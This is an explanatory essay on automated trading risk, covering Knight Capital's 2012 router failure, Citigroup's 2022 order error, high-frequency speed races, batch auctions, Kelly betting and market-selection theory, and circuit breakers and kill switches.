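The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m., when a Knight system began sending automatic e-mails in response to some customers' orders for early trading. The e-mails mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

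Once trading began, the unwanted shares collected in an internal account with a $2 million position limit. Positions grew by an average of almost $2.5 million a second that morning, so at that pace they would have passed the limit in under a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. If Knight had set an automatic firm-wide stop at $100 million, the router would have reached it in about 40 seconds at the same pace, and a 7% loss on that position would have been $7 million.

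Knight had a rule that capped how far an order's price could be from the best price in the market, but it did not apply to the 212 orders because Knight had received them before the market opened, for the exchange's opening auction.

Senior staff almost immediately saw positions building up in the account on PMON, Knight's main tool for monitoring risk. PMON recorded positions only after the trades had happened, issued no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so users had to know them. It also fell behind and gave inaccurate figures when trading was heavy, as it was that morning. The account normally held leftover positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Knight had already built an automatic shutdown for some strategies in another trading group, which stopped them when their losses passed a limit.

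Knight had no procedure for such an emergency, and its technology staff searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly and went back to the previous version, a common response to a bad software update. The previous version included Power Peg, and customers' orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", so orders now started Power Peg on those seven servers too.

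The SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A kill switch, which cuts a program or firm off from the market, is useful only if staff know when to use it.

### What the market access rule required

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this kind of accident. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash, and its main requirements took effect in July 2011. It requires brokers with direct access to the exchanges to check orders before they reach the market. The checks must block orders that would take a customer or the whole firm past a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look mistaken because of their price or size or because they duplicate earlier ones. The firm must keep a written description of its controls and review them regularly, and its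 chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance department met with business and technology staff and concluded that the firm satisfied it. They had mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, which could not reveal missing controls. Nobody considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or noticed that PMON could not block an order.

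Later reviews had the same gap. Staff disagreed about whether some written procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only confirm that they existed. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls complied. Eight senior employees had signed similar wording. The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* lists this among the violations. However, the SEC found the wording was an honest drafting error, and correct wording would not have stopped the router.

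Knight had also had a more useful warning in October 2011. It ran a weekend test of its disaster recovery systems with made-up data, and on Monday morning one of its market-making desks kept quoting prices based on that data, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added an item to a checklist. It did not consider whether its other systems could also send unintended orders. The desk had made other mistaken trades around that time, yet Knight did not add the desk to the written description of its controls until July 2012.

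The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule. Daniel Hawke, head of the SEC unit that investigated, said that firms must examine each component of their systems and "ask themselves what would happen if the component malfunctions".

The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule, so the case cannot show that a firm that obeys it is unsafe. The SEC suggested a check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which would have caught the fault almost immediately. But the rule requires "reasonably designed" controls, and each firm has to judge its own. Knight was in breach for more than a year while its staff believed it complied, and the SEC acted only after the loss. WilmerHale points out that the SEC had issued no formal guidance on the rule.

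### The rescue of Knight

Until that week, Knight had been one of the biggest beneficiaries of the move to electronic trading, as Popper (2012) reports in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*. The loss exceeded its second-quarter revenue of $289 million. Its shares fell 32% on Wednesday and another 63% on Thursday, to $2.58.

Knight relied on short-term funding, and its lenders and customers were losing confidence, so it might not have survived another week. According to a notice from Knight Capital Group (2012), investors paid $400 million on Monday 6 August for preferred shares convertible into about 73% of the company. The exchange's rules normally require a shareholder vote on a deal of that size, but Knight used an exception for firms in danger of failing.

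In a press release the same day, Knight Capital Group (2012) named the investors, who included the investment bank Jefferies, the broker TD Ameritrade and GETCO, another automated trading firm. Jefferies, which arranged the deal, had settled a case with Nasdaq under the market access rule eight months earlier. In July 2013 Knight merged with GETCO to form KCG Holdings.

### Why the market did not crash

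In 75 stocks, Knight accounted for more than 20% of the trading and the price moved by more than 5%. In 37 of those, it accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Other traders got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have, depending on whether they were buying or selling.

The S&P 500 lost just over 4 points and soon recovered, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms’ shares* (2012). It ended the day down 0.3%. Financial Advisor reported that trading paused in at least six stocks under the circuit breakers regulators had introduced after the Flash Crash. Mary Schapiro, then SEC chair, said these measures had helped to limit the damage, in a statement reprinted by the law firm CMS (2012). The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, where prices were at least 30% away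 from the opening price. Knight wanted to cancel many more trades, but the SEC refused, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by the campaign group Better Markets in *Please Tell the Regulators* (2012).

Luck may have done more than circuit breakers to limit the effect on the wider market. Knight's unwanted purchases and short sales differed by only about $350 million, so they pushed some shares up and others down by similar amounts. The 212 customer orders probably included a mix of buying and selling. If nearly all of them had been sales, the same fault would have produced over $6 billion of sales, more than the $4.1 billion sale of E-mini contracts in the Flash Crash.

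Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Sağlam (2021), in *Slow-moving capital and execution costs*, found that prices moved by about 4% in the stocks where Knight built up large positions. Prices and spreads took a day to return to normal, but large investors' trading costs stayed higher for more than a week. One possible explanation is that the firms that supply liquidity were slow to replace the capital they had lost, although large investors might also have become more cautious.

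### Faults inside a firm and faults between firms

An inspector with access to Knight's eight servers could have found and removed the fault the day before the loss. In August 2007, by contrast, each fund could have lost money even if its own software had passed inspection, because the danger came from other funds' holdings. The market access rule would not have helped those funds, since nobody placed a mistaken order.

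Knight's failure resulted from several small decisions, made years apart by different people, that caused harm only in combination. In *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*, Min and Borch (2022) argue that automated markets are prone to this kind of accident because their parts interact in complex ways and affect each other very fast. They drew on 189 interviews with market participants and fieldwork at a trading firm, and applied a theory that the sociologist Charles Perrow developed for technological accidents. They suggest that trading firms could reduce some of the risk by borrowing practices from organizations that run hazardous technology with few accidents.

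Those practices need someone with authority over all the parts. Knight's managers had that authority over the router, the e-mails and the account limits, though they did not use it well. No manager has it over ten competing funds or all the firms that trade the E-mini. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* criticizes regulators for assuming that market-wide trouble can be traced to a single faulty firm, and for placing legal duties on individual firms. Checks on each firm would suit a case like Knight's much better than one like August 2007.

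The two kinds of failure can also worsen each other. Knight handled a tenth of US share trading, and its collapse would have removed a large market maker when the affected stocks were already short of liquidity. According to the Wall Street Journal report cited by Better Markets, experts thought regulators were more worried by Knight's loss of capital than by the Flash Crash.

### Citigroup's $444 billion typing error

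Almost ten years later, on 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary made a mistake in an order that tested much the same defences. Two UK regulators investigated: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of large firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes step by step how the order passed through the bank's systems.

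The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The usual tool for building the basket was not working, so the trader used the order system directly and typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. The quantity was in units of a share index worth about $7,684 each, and the basket came to $444 billion.

One figure on the screen, the quantity multiplied by the index price, should have revealed this. But the price feed was down, and the system used −1 as the price. The trader saw −58,000,000, which looked right, and continued without checking other boxes that showed the true value.

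A single pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which a trader could not override. Most were soft blocks, and the trader overrode them all with one click. Another pop-up showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | Orders for single stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket created by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
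| Hard blocks cancelled | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system rejected (missing data or closed markets) | 7 | $7 billion |
| Controls suspended after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Remained active until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed a fast-growing position on a risk screen and cancelled the order, 14 minutes after it began to trade. The algorithm was spreading the sale over the whole day, so only a small part of the remaining orders had reached the market. Citigroup lost $48 million and was fined about £62 million.

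An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes. The FCA says only that the fall coincided with Citigroup's sale, but it was much bigger than the S&P 500's move in 2012, even though Citigroup's trades were worth about a fifth of Knight's positions. Citigroup was only selling, and its mistake came on a UK public holiday, when fewer people were probably trading.

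Automatic controls had clearly improved on Knight's, since they stopped about 94% of the basket by value, but human monitoring had not improved. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about very large orders. Its staff were phoning colleagues and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. Another team e-mailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

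The most important missing control was a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013, nine months after Knight's accident, but the bank never added one in London. A separate control suspended sales of a stock once its price moved by a set amount. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

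The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) also describes an error at Citigroup in May 2021, much closer to Knight's. The bank had asked its technology staff to switch off a check in its order router that another system already performed, but a software bug also switched off the check for duplicate orders. One client's order later produced 1,066,493 child orders at about 600 a second. The exchange, not Citigroup, noticed the problem. At that rate the program must have run for about half an hour before Citigroup stopped it. The bank corrected the fault within two days, but a year later its London desk's only limit on the total value of a basket was a $100 million soft block, which a trader could override.

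Supervisors had warned Citigroup about its controls repeatedly since 2018. Citigroup was probably not alone, because the PRA had written to firms across the industry in August 2020 about their lack of progress on trading controls. Still, two well-known accidents cannot show how much controls improved in general, because errors that pre-trade checks stop cause no loss and rarely become public.

Within two weeks of the mistake, Citigroup set a hard block on baskets worth more than $4 billion at its London desk, matching New York, and cut the limit for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million. A mistaken basket of $3.9 billion, nearly three times what the bank sold on 2 May, would still pass the new basket limit, though the other limits might stop part of it.

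## Does competition reward the most efficient strategy or the sturdiest one?

Until August 2012, Knight looked like one of the winners of automated trading. Firms gained orders by being cheap and fast, and customers could compare their prices but not their systems for halting trading in an emergency. Researchers have measured the competition on speed in detail.

### The race to be first

The E-mini future and the SPY fund follow the same index, so whoever trades first on a gap between their prices makes a nearly riskless profit. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, measured these gaps from 2005 to 2011. Their median duration fell from 97 milliseconds to 7 over that period, but the median profit hardly changed, at about 0.08 index points per unit traded. The number of gaps depended mostly on how much prices were moving.

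More competition usually shrinks a profit. In Farmer's model, ten traders who find the same pattern leave only about a tenth of it. Here competition made the price gaps close faster but did not make them smaller, because each jump in one price opens a new gap. The first trader to reach a gap takes the whole profit, so firms spent heavily on speed. In 2010 Spread Networks opened a straighter cable between Chicago and New York that cost about $300 million and cut the round trip from 16 to 13 thousandths of a second. Microwave links soon made it obsolete.

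Suppose five equally fast programs watch the futures price, and one of them is a market maker with an offer waiting in the fund's order book. When the futures price jumps, the market maker tries to cancel the offer and the other four try to buy it. The exchange handles their messages one at a time, in random order, so the market maker loses four times out of five. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021) explain in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* that with *N* programs the probability is (*N* − 1)/*N*. Market makers widen their spreads to cover the expected loss, which raises costs for other traders.

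A program that becomes slightly faster than its rivals wins every time until they catch up. The odds then return to what they were before, but everyone has paid for a more expensive network. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) treats this as a prisoner's dilemma, the game Farmer used to explain why traders put too much money into a pattern.

### What the races cost

The 2015 study put the value of the gaps between the E-mini and SPY at about $75 million a year, but nobody could tell how much all such races were worth, because ordinary market data omit the losing orders, which arrive too late to change the order book. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, solved this problem with the London Stock Exchange's message records, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel. The FCA used its legal powers to get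 the records, which hold about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015 and cover the 350 largest listed UK companies.

The researchers counted an event as a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel offers in the same share at the same price and almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per day in the average FTSE 100 share (one of the 100 largest companies) | 537 |
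| Median time between the first success and the first failure | 46 millionths of a second |
| Time that races take up in a FTSE 100 share's trading day | 0.043 seconds |
| Share of FTSE 100 trading volume that takes place in races | 22% |
| Races won by the six most successful firms | 82% |
| Average prize | about £2 |

Random timing would produce only one or two such coincidences per share per day, so almost all of these are real races. They are so close that in about 4% of them, the first message to reach the exchange lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

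The six leading firms took about 80% of the offers traded in races but supplied only 42% of them. Four of the six took five times as much as they supplied. Much of the money therefore went from slower firms, which left offers in the book, to a few very fast ones.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races cost a trader about 0.5 basis points, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. That is small, but the average spread was only a little over 3 basis points, so they calculate that removing the races would cut the cost of liquidity by 17%. They estimate the worldwide cost in share markets at about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. That figure is extrapolated from nine weeks on one exchange, and Budish, a co-author, had already proposed a reform to end such races. The count of races depends much less on theory, because the exchange recorded the failed attempts.

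### Automation still made trading cheaper

Over the same decades trading became cheaper for investors, partly because of automation. The best early evidence comes from the New York Stock Exchange, where specialists used to publish the best prices by hand. In early 2003 the exchange began publishing them automatically, a few groups of shares at a time, which gave trading programs faster feedback. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011), by Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, compares shares before and after the change and finds that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and reduced market makers' losses to better-informed traders, particularly in large companies. *Algorithmic Trading and Market Quality*, which covers 42 share markets from 2001 to 2011, also finds better liquidity on average and lower costs for large investors, but also bigger short-term price swings.

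These findings are compatible with an expensive speed race. Aquilina and colleagues accept that automation made trading cheaper, but point out that most of the fall in costs seems to have happened between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Firms could have cut costs by replacing people with programs without also competing over millionths of a second.

*Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues, 2026) separates liquidity-supplying HFT, which posts offers and waits, from liquidity-demanding HFT, which takes other traders' offers. Its model, trained on 2009 Nasdaq data that identify HFTs' trades, estimates both kinds of activity in 8,314 US shares from 2010 to 2023. A one-standard-deviation increase in liquidity-supplying HFT went with spreads 28% lower, and the same increase in liquidity-demanding HFT went with spreads 38% higher. Total HFT volume mixes the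 two, which is probably one reason studies of it have long disagreed.

Ibikunle and colleagues do not treat these percentages as precise causal effects. HFTs choose where to trade, and the researchers applied the model to trading up to fourteen years after its training data. However, a model trained on 2009 data from Euronext Paris predicted HFT in 2017 as well as it did in 2010.

Market rules also influence the kind of trading that speed encourages. In China, an investor who buys a share generally cannot sell it until the next day, so a market maker can't buy and resell the same shares within minutes. *Tracking High-Frequency Trading Activity in China and Its Effects on Market Quality* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the opening minutes on the Shenzhen exchange, when congestion delays order data for some shares more than others. Faster data led to more orders that took waiting offers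 at exactly the best price. Short-term price variation and losses to better-informed traders rose, while pricing errors fell modestly. Results from American market making therefore may not apply in Shenzhen.

### Batch auctions

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them at a single price.

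Suppose a sniper is 10 millionths of a second faster than a market maker. In continuous trading, this lead is enough to win. With an auction every tenth of a second, it matters only if the news arrives in the last 10 millionths of a second before an auction, which happens one time in 10,000. If several snipers catch an old offer, they must outbid each other within the auction, so most of the gain goes to the offer's owner.

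The main objections are about liquidity and uncertainty. *Augmenting Batch Exchanges with Constant Function Market Makers* (2022) reports critics' arguments that firms that now profit from speed would have no reason to supply offers, and that traders would be less sure what price they would get. Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022), a paper by one of the largest market-making firms, adds that if an exchange ignores arrival time and fills orders in proportion to size, traders have a reason to send larger orders than they want filled.

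The best natural test is the Taiwan Stock Exchange's move in the other direction. On 23 March 2020 it switched from auctions every five seconds to continuous trading, and researchers reached opposite conclusions about the change.

Indriawan and colleagues compared the 100 largest Taiwanese shares with shares in South Korea. After the switch, market makers lost more to faster or better-informed traders, and trading costs rose. The increase was largest in heavily traded shares. In lightly traded shares, other savings offset the increase. Measures of price accuracy gave mixed results.

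Citadel Securities used Hong Kong for comparison and found benefits for investors on almost every measure. The number of shares waiting near the market price more than doubled, and the firm estimates that investors save 550 million to 1.36 billion Taiwan dollars a year. The lower figure is based on a fall in two-minute price swings from 0.0147% to 0.0139%, which the firm treats as a fall in the spread because auctions have no published spread. Indriawan and colleagues instead estimated spreads from the orders left over after each auction, which is closer to what a trader would pay. Citadel Securities also reports 15% higher trading volume, but it got that figure by subtracting Hong Kong's 80% rise from Taiwan's 95% rise. Taiwan's volume grew about 8% relative to Hong Kong's.

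The academic study is more convincing on costs, because Citadel Securities makes its money in continuous markets and its paper uses a single, cruder comparison. Both studies had to separate the effects of the switch from those of the pandemic, which began in the same month. Both also looked at a five-second wait, fifty times as long as the tenth of a second in the reform proposers' example, so neither tests that version of the reform.

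Shorter auctions already run in Europe. Zhang and Ibikunle (2021), in *Frequent Batch Auctions under Liquidity Constraints*, studied sub-second auctions that grew after regulators restricted trading on venues that hide orders. The auctions reduced losses to better-informed traders but replaced only part of the liquidity lost through the restrictions. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) cites figures the EU's markets regulator published in April 2026, which show that continuous trading on open order books declined between 2022 and 2025 while batch auctions and other alternatives grew. It also offers a theoretical reason why batch auctions might still serve traders worse than a well-functioning continuous market. *Clearing time randomization and transaction fees for auction market design* (2024) cites a study of German electricity trading in which batch auctions would lower volume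 but give more accurate prices and cheaper trading. It concludes that neither design is best on every measure.

*Minimalist Market Design* (2024) reports that no major exchange has adopted the proposed batch auctions. Exchanges earn money from trading volume, and Indriawan and colleagues found that volume rose when Taiwan gave up auctions, probably because snipers trade so much. An exchange that ended the race would lose some of its best customers. Even if batch auctions are cheaper for investors, competition may never lead exchanges to adopt them.

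### Why a good bet can still ruin the bettor

Suppose a trader can make a bet repeatedly, wins 55% of the time, and gains or loses exactly the amount staked. Staking everything each time maximizes average wealth, which grows 10% per bet. The average comes almost entirely from very rare winning streaks. After ten bets, this trader has a 0.25% chance of holding 1,024 times the original money and a 99.75% chance of having nothing.

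For a trader who stakes a fraction *s* of current wealth each time, long-run growth per bet is:

*g* = 0.55 × ln(1 + *s*) + 0.45 × ln(1 − *s*)

The Kelly criterion, which the fourth fund followed in Scholl's simulation, sets *s* to the value that maximizes the growth rate *g*. At even odds, that value is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, which is 10% here.

| Stake | Average growth in wealth per bet | Long-run growth *g* | $1,000 after 1,000 bets with 550 wins |
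|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 0.0038 | about $43,000 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.0050 | about $150,000 |
| 20% | 2% | −0.0001 | about $870 |
| 30% | 3% | −0.0162 | less than one cent |
| 100% | 10% | ruin | nothing |

A larger stake raises the average return but makes each loss harder to recover from. At a 20% stake, one win and one loss leave 1.2 × 0.8 = 96% of the starting money. The 55% win rate does not quite make up for that 4% loss.

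Short contests can have the opposite result. If two traders make the same ten bets, one staking 10% and the other 30%, the bolder trader finishes ahead when at least seven bets win, which has a probability of 27%. The bolder trader's chance of being ahead falls to about 13% after 100 bets and below one in a thousand after 1,000.

The problem gets worse with more traders. Suppose 50 cautious traders stake 10% of their money on each bet and 50 bold traders stake 30%, and each has independent luck. After ten bets, a cautious trader who has won every time has 2.6 times the starting money, while a bold trader who has won eight times has 4 times. The probability that at least one of the 50 bold traders wins eight or more bets is over 99%. An investor who moves money to the trader with the highest return will therefore almost certainly pick one whose method loses money in the long run.

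Staking less than 10% has another advantage, because real traders have to estimate their odds. If the true chance of winning is 52.5% rather than 55%, a trader's capital doesn't grow with a 10% stake but still grows with a 5% stake. If the 55% estimate is right, the 5% stake gives up only a quarter of the possible growth. Staking half the theoretical best amount therefore protects against overestimating an edge by a factor of two. Farmer thought even the best traders could easily misjudge their price impact by that much.

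### Who ends up with the wealth

Economists have long argued that markets eliminate bad forecasters. Milton Friedman made a version of this argument in 1953, saying that traders who buy high and sell low lose their money, so those who remain behave as if they were rational. Later work proves parts of the argument, but the results depend a good deal on the assumptions.

In a 1992 paper, Blume and Easley studied people who all save the same fraction of their wealth. Those who maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth, as a Kelly bettor does, end up with all the wealth in the market. If nobody does this, the winner need not be the best forecaster. In the betting example, a trader who correctly believes the chance of winning is 55% but stakes 30% of their wealth on each bet goes broke, while one who wrongly believes the chance is 53% and stakes 6% gets richer over time.

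People in real life also choose how much to save. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proves that when they do, and all are equally patient, the accurate forecasters end up with all the wealth. Attitudes to risk then don't affect who survives, because saving more can make up for a portfolio that grows more slowly.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extend the result to people who differ in patience. They assume complete markets, in which people can buy or sell a claim on every possible event and so insure against anything. In the simplest case each trader has a score:

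score = ln *β* − *D*

Here *β* is the trader's discount factor, or how much the trader values consumption next year relative to this year, and *D* measures how wrong the trader's beliefs are. For an event with true probability *p* and believed probability *q*, *D* = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)). A trader's share of the wealth shrinks towards zero if another trader has a higher score.

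Suppose the true probability is 55%. A trader who believes 55% has a *D* of zero, and one who believes 60% has a *D* of 0.0051. If both are equally patient, the accurate trader wins. The 0.0051 gap equals the difference in growth between the 10% and 20% stakes in the table, because Kelly bettors with these beliefs stake those amounts. But if the mistaken trader's *β* is 0.96 and the accurate one's is 0.95, patience adds 0.0105 to the mistaken trader's score, which outweighs the 0.0051, and the accurate trader loses everything. So even with complete markets, a more patient trader with less accurate beliefs can end up with the wealth.

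Blume and Easley also show that among people who learn from evidence by the rules of probability, the market favours those who started with fewer possibilities to consider, provided the truth was among them. Massari (2013), in *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, later gave a counterexample to their theorem on when a trader's wealth share must shrink to zero if traders learn and differ in patience. The result for incomplete markets matters more here, because no real market lets people insure against every event. In such markets selection can fail, and a trader's attitude to risk can again decide who survives.

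In a 2009 working paper, Kogan, Ross and colleagues examined how far the argument extends. Selection works if either the economy's resources or people's aversion to risk stays within fixed bounds, but it fails in many models where neither does. They also separate survival from influence, since a trader's effect on prices depends on how much their share of consumption fluctuates rather than on how large it is.

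Selection can also make a market less accurate. Suppose the true probability of an event is 55%, and three traders believe it is 50%, 57% and 60%. If they have equal wealth and are Kelly bettors with the same patience, the market's implied probability is the average of their beliefs, 55.7%. The trader who believes 57% has the smallest error and eventually owns everything, so the market settles at 57%, further from the truth. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes the general point that standard models that select the most accurate person lose the accuracy that comes from opposite errors cancelling out.

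All these results describe long-run outcomes. With a score difference of 0.0051, it takes about 135 bets for the mistaken trader's wealth to halve relative to the accurate one's. That is more than a century at one bet a year, but about two minutes for a program that trades every second. Scholl's 400-year calculation suggests that ordinary investment funds may never reach the long-run outcome.

### When the better-informed trader loses first

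De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann (1990), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, model two assets that pay identical dividends. Noise traders' changing moods make the price of one of them swing. Rational investors have short horizons and may have to sell when the mood is bad, so they are wary of that asset. Noise traders who are too optimistic on average hold more of it and can earn higher average returns than rational investors, as compensation for bearing a risk that noise traders create.

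A higher average return doesn't guarantee survival, as the betting table shows. *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (1991), by the same four economists, showed that traders who underestimate risk can still come to hold most of the wealth. The table helps explain how. A very cautious but rational trader might stake 5%, while an equally cautious trader who underestimates the risk might stake 10% and grow their wealth faster. The mistake happens to move the second trader closer to the Kelly stake, but a bigger mistake would be ruinous. The model assumes that noise traders don't move prices, which becomes harder to believe once they own most of the market.

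*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) considers a professional who is right about prices but manages other people's money. Suppose a fund with $90 million buys a million units of an asset that is worth $100 but priced at $90. The price then falls 10%, to $81. If clients leave their money in the fund, it still owns all its units and has $81 million at the market price.

But clients see only the loss. In the simplest version of the model, the fund's money changes by *a* times its return, where *a* works like the reinvestment rate *f* in the three-strategy model. With *a* = 3, clients withdraw another $18 million, leaving the fund with $63 million. It has to sell 222,000 units at $81, even though the expected gain from holding them to $100 has risen from 11% to 23%. The withdrawals leave the fund least able to correct the price when the error is largest, and the sales push the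 price further from its true value.

August 2007 fits this description fairly well, though lenders and internal risk limits, as well as clients, could force funds to cut positions. A fund that cut its positions midweek lost far more than one that held on until Friday. Several firms were probably right about their shares and still lost heavily because they could not wait. Long horizons and capital that clients can't withdraw protect a fund from this, and both depend on its contracts rather than its forecasts.

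### Safe firms and a fragile market

Small positions and quick exits make a trading firm sturdy, but they can make the market fragile because sellers need buyers who will hold what they buy.

Suppose 20 firms make markets in the E-mini, each with $10 million of capital. A contract is worth $55,000, so a 5% fall costs $2,750 per contract. A firm that never holds more than 250 contracts loses at most about $0.7 million in such a fall and survives, while a firm that holds 5,000 loses nearly $14 million and goes bankrupt.

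Together, though, the 20 cautious firms can absorb only 5,000 contracts, because each holds at most 250. If each were willing to hold 5,000, they could absorb 100,000, more than the 75,000-contract sale of 6 May 2010, and the 5% fall might never have happened. But if just one firm raises its limit to 5,000, the total rises to only 9,750, and that firm probably fails in the next crash. The real HFTs of 2010 together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, as one would expect if competition had favoured firms that protect themselves.

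This invented example assumes a fixed price fall and leaves out a danger of bigger positions. Large holders who run out of money have to sell, as the leveraged funds did in 2007. If the price still fell 5%, the result would be disastrous with twenty firms each holding 5,000 contracts on $10 million of capital. More capital per contract would make the firms and the market sturdier, but it lowers each firm's return on its capital, and a rival with less capital per contract can quote better prices on ordinary days.

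Some evidence also suggests that fast traders do not always leave under stress. Spreads widened sharply during the pandemic, but Ibikunle and colleagues found that the association between liquidity-supplying HFT and lower spreads became 28% stronger. They conclude that fragility in short episodes need not extend to long crises. That seems reasonable, because in a crisis that lasts weeks, market makers have time to reduce their positions, adjust their programs and earn the wider spreads. In the five minutes of the Flash Crash, they had time only to reach their limits, and the study's daily averages would not reveal such a brief withdrawal.

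### One goal or a collection of rules?

People often assume that long competition produces firms that consistently pursue a single goal and base every decision on expected profit and risk. The selection theorems give this some support. Under Blume and Easley's 1992 assumptions, whoever ends up with the wealth behaves as if maximizing its logarithm, whatever their actual goal.

Some kinds of inconsistency also lose a trading firm money directly. If one desk will buy a share at $10.02 while another sells it at $10.00, outsiders can buy from the second desk and sell to the first until the firm notices. Programs search for such gaps all day, so a firm has a strong reason to make its desks agree on a price.

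Actual firms look less unified internally. Aquilina and colleagues counted separate trading desks at one firm as separate competitors, because the desks may race each other for the same offer. Knight's router, account limits and monitoring screen followed different rules and did not share the information that would have stopped the loss. The HFTs of 2010 traded within tight position limits, and many firms' systems stopped automatically after large price moves, even though the price gaps between markets had become unusually profitable. People had set those limits in advance because they did not trust the programs' calculations in conditions the programs had never encountered.

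Any consistent behaviour maximizes something if the goal can be chosen afterwards, so a firm can be called a maximizer by treating its position limit as an extremely strong dislike of holding one more contract, but this description predicts nothing. A more useful test is whether an outsider who knows the firm's goal can predict what it will do in a new situation. The outsider probably can when the firm is quoting prices in a busy market, since firms make these decisions thousands of times a day and soon find out which ones lose money. In a rare emergency, the firm's list of limits would be a better guide.

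Competition may also do little to improve those limits. Suppose a firm with good automatic stops grows 8% a year. A firm without them saves the expense and grows 10%, but has a 5% chance each year of a fault that destroys it. After ten years, about 12 of 20 unprotected firms would still be in business, and each would be about 20% bigger than a protected firm that started at the same size. Anyone who studied the industry's largest firms might then conclude that stops are a waste of money. A rule that applies to every firm, such as the market access rule, removes the advantage of going without stops, though Knight's breach of that rule went unpunished until after its loss.

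## Do circuit breakers and kill switches work?

A firm that builds good emergency stops pays their full cost, but much of the benefit goes to other traders. Exchanges and regulators therefore impose some stops on everyone, ranging from checks on single orders to a halt in trading of all US shares.

| What stops | Trigger | During the stop | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order | Its price or size is outside a limit | The broker or exchange rejects it, and all other trading continues | The trader sends a corrected order |
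| One firm (kill switch) | Someone decides to stop the firm, or its positions or losses pass a preset limit | The firm's waiting orders disappear and it cannot send new ones | Staff find the fault and reconnect the firm |
| One US share or fund (limit up-limit down) | The best bid or ask stays at the edge of a price band for 15 seconds | Nobody can trade that share or fund for five minutes | An auction on the exchange that lists it |
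| One exchange's contract (CME's stop logic) | A chain of stop orders would move the price too far | Trading pauses for seconds, as the E-mini did in 2010, while traders enter and cancel orders | An auction |
| All US shares and share options | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous close | Trading stops for 15 minutes, or for the rest of the day at 20% | Auctions for each share, or a normal opening the next day |

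Checks on single orders are the least controversial, because they interrupt only the trader who sent the order. Brokers run them under the market access rule, and exchanges add their own. The exchange 24X, which rejects orders priced too far from the market, began applying the same limits at all hours in December 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Exchange Shields Traders from Wild Price Blunders in All Sessions* (2025). These checks cannot catch a fault that produces many small orders at sensible prices, such as the one in Knight's router.

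A kill switch can catch that fault if it adds up the firm's orders, positions or losses. But it leaves the firm with its existing positions and removes the firm's offers from the order book. The market can easily function without one firm's offers, but not without everyone's, as the Flash Crash showed.

There is little public evidence on how well kill switches work. A firm that uses one early suffers a small loss that it has no reason to publicize, so most of the well-known cases are like Knight's, where the firm had no switch or did not use it in time.

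### Price bands for single shares

The SEC approved the limit up-limit down plan in 2012 to replace the simpler pauses for individual shares that regulators had introduced after the Flash Crash. The plan sets a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. For large companies whose shares cost more than $3, the band is 5% on either side, so a share with an average price of $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. The band doubles in the last 25 minutes of the day. Shares of smaller companies that cost more than $3 have a 10% band, and cheaper shares have wider ones.

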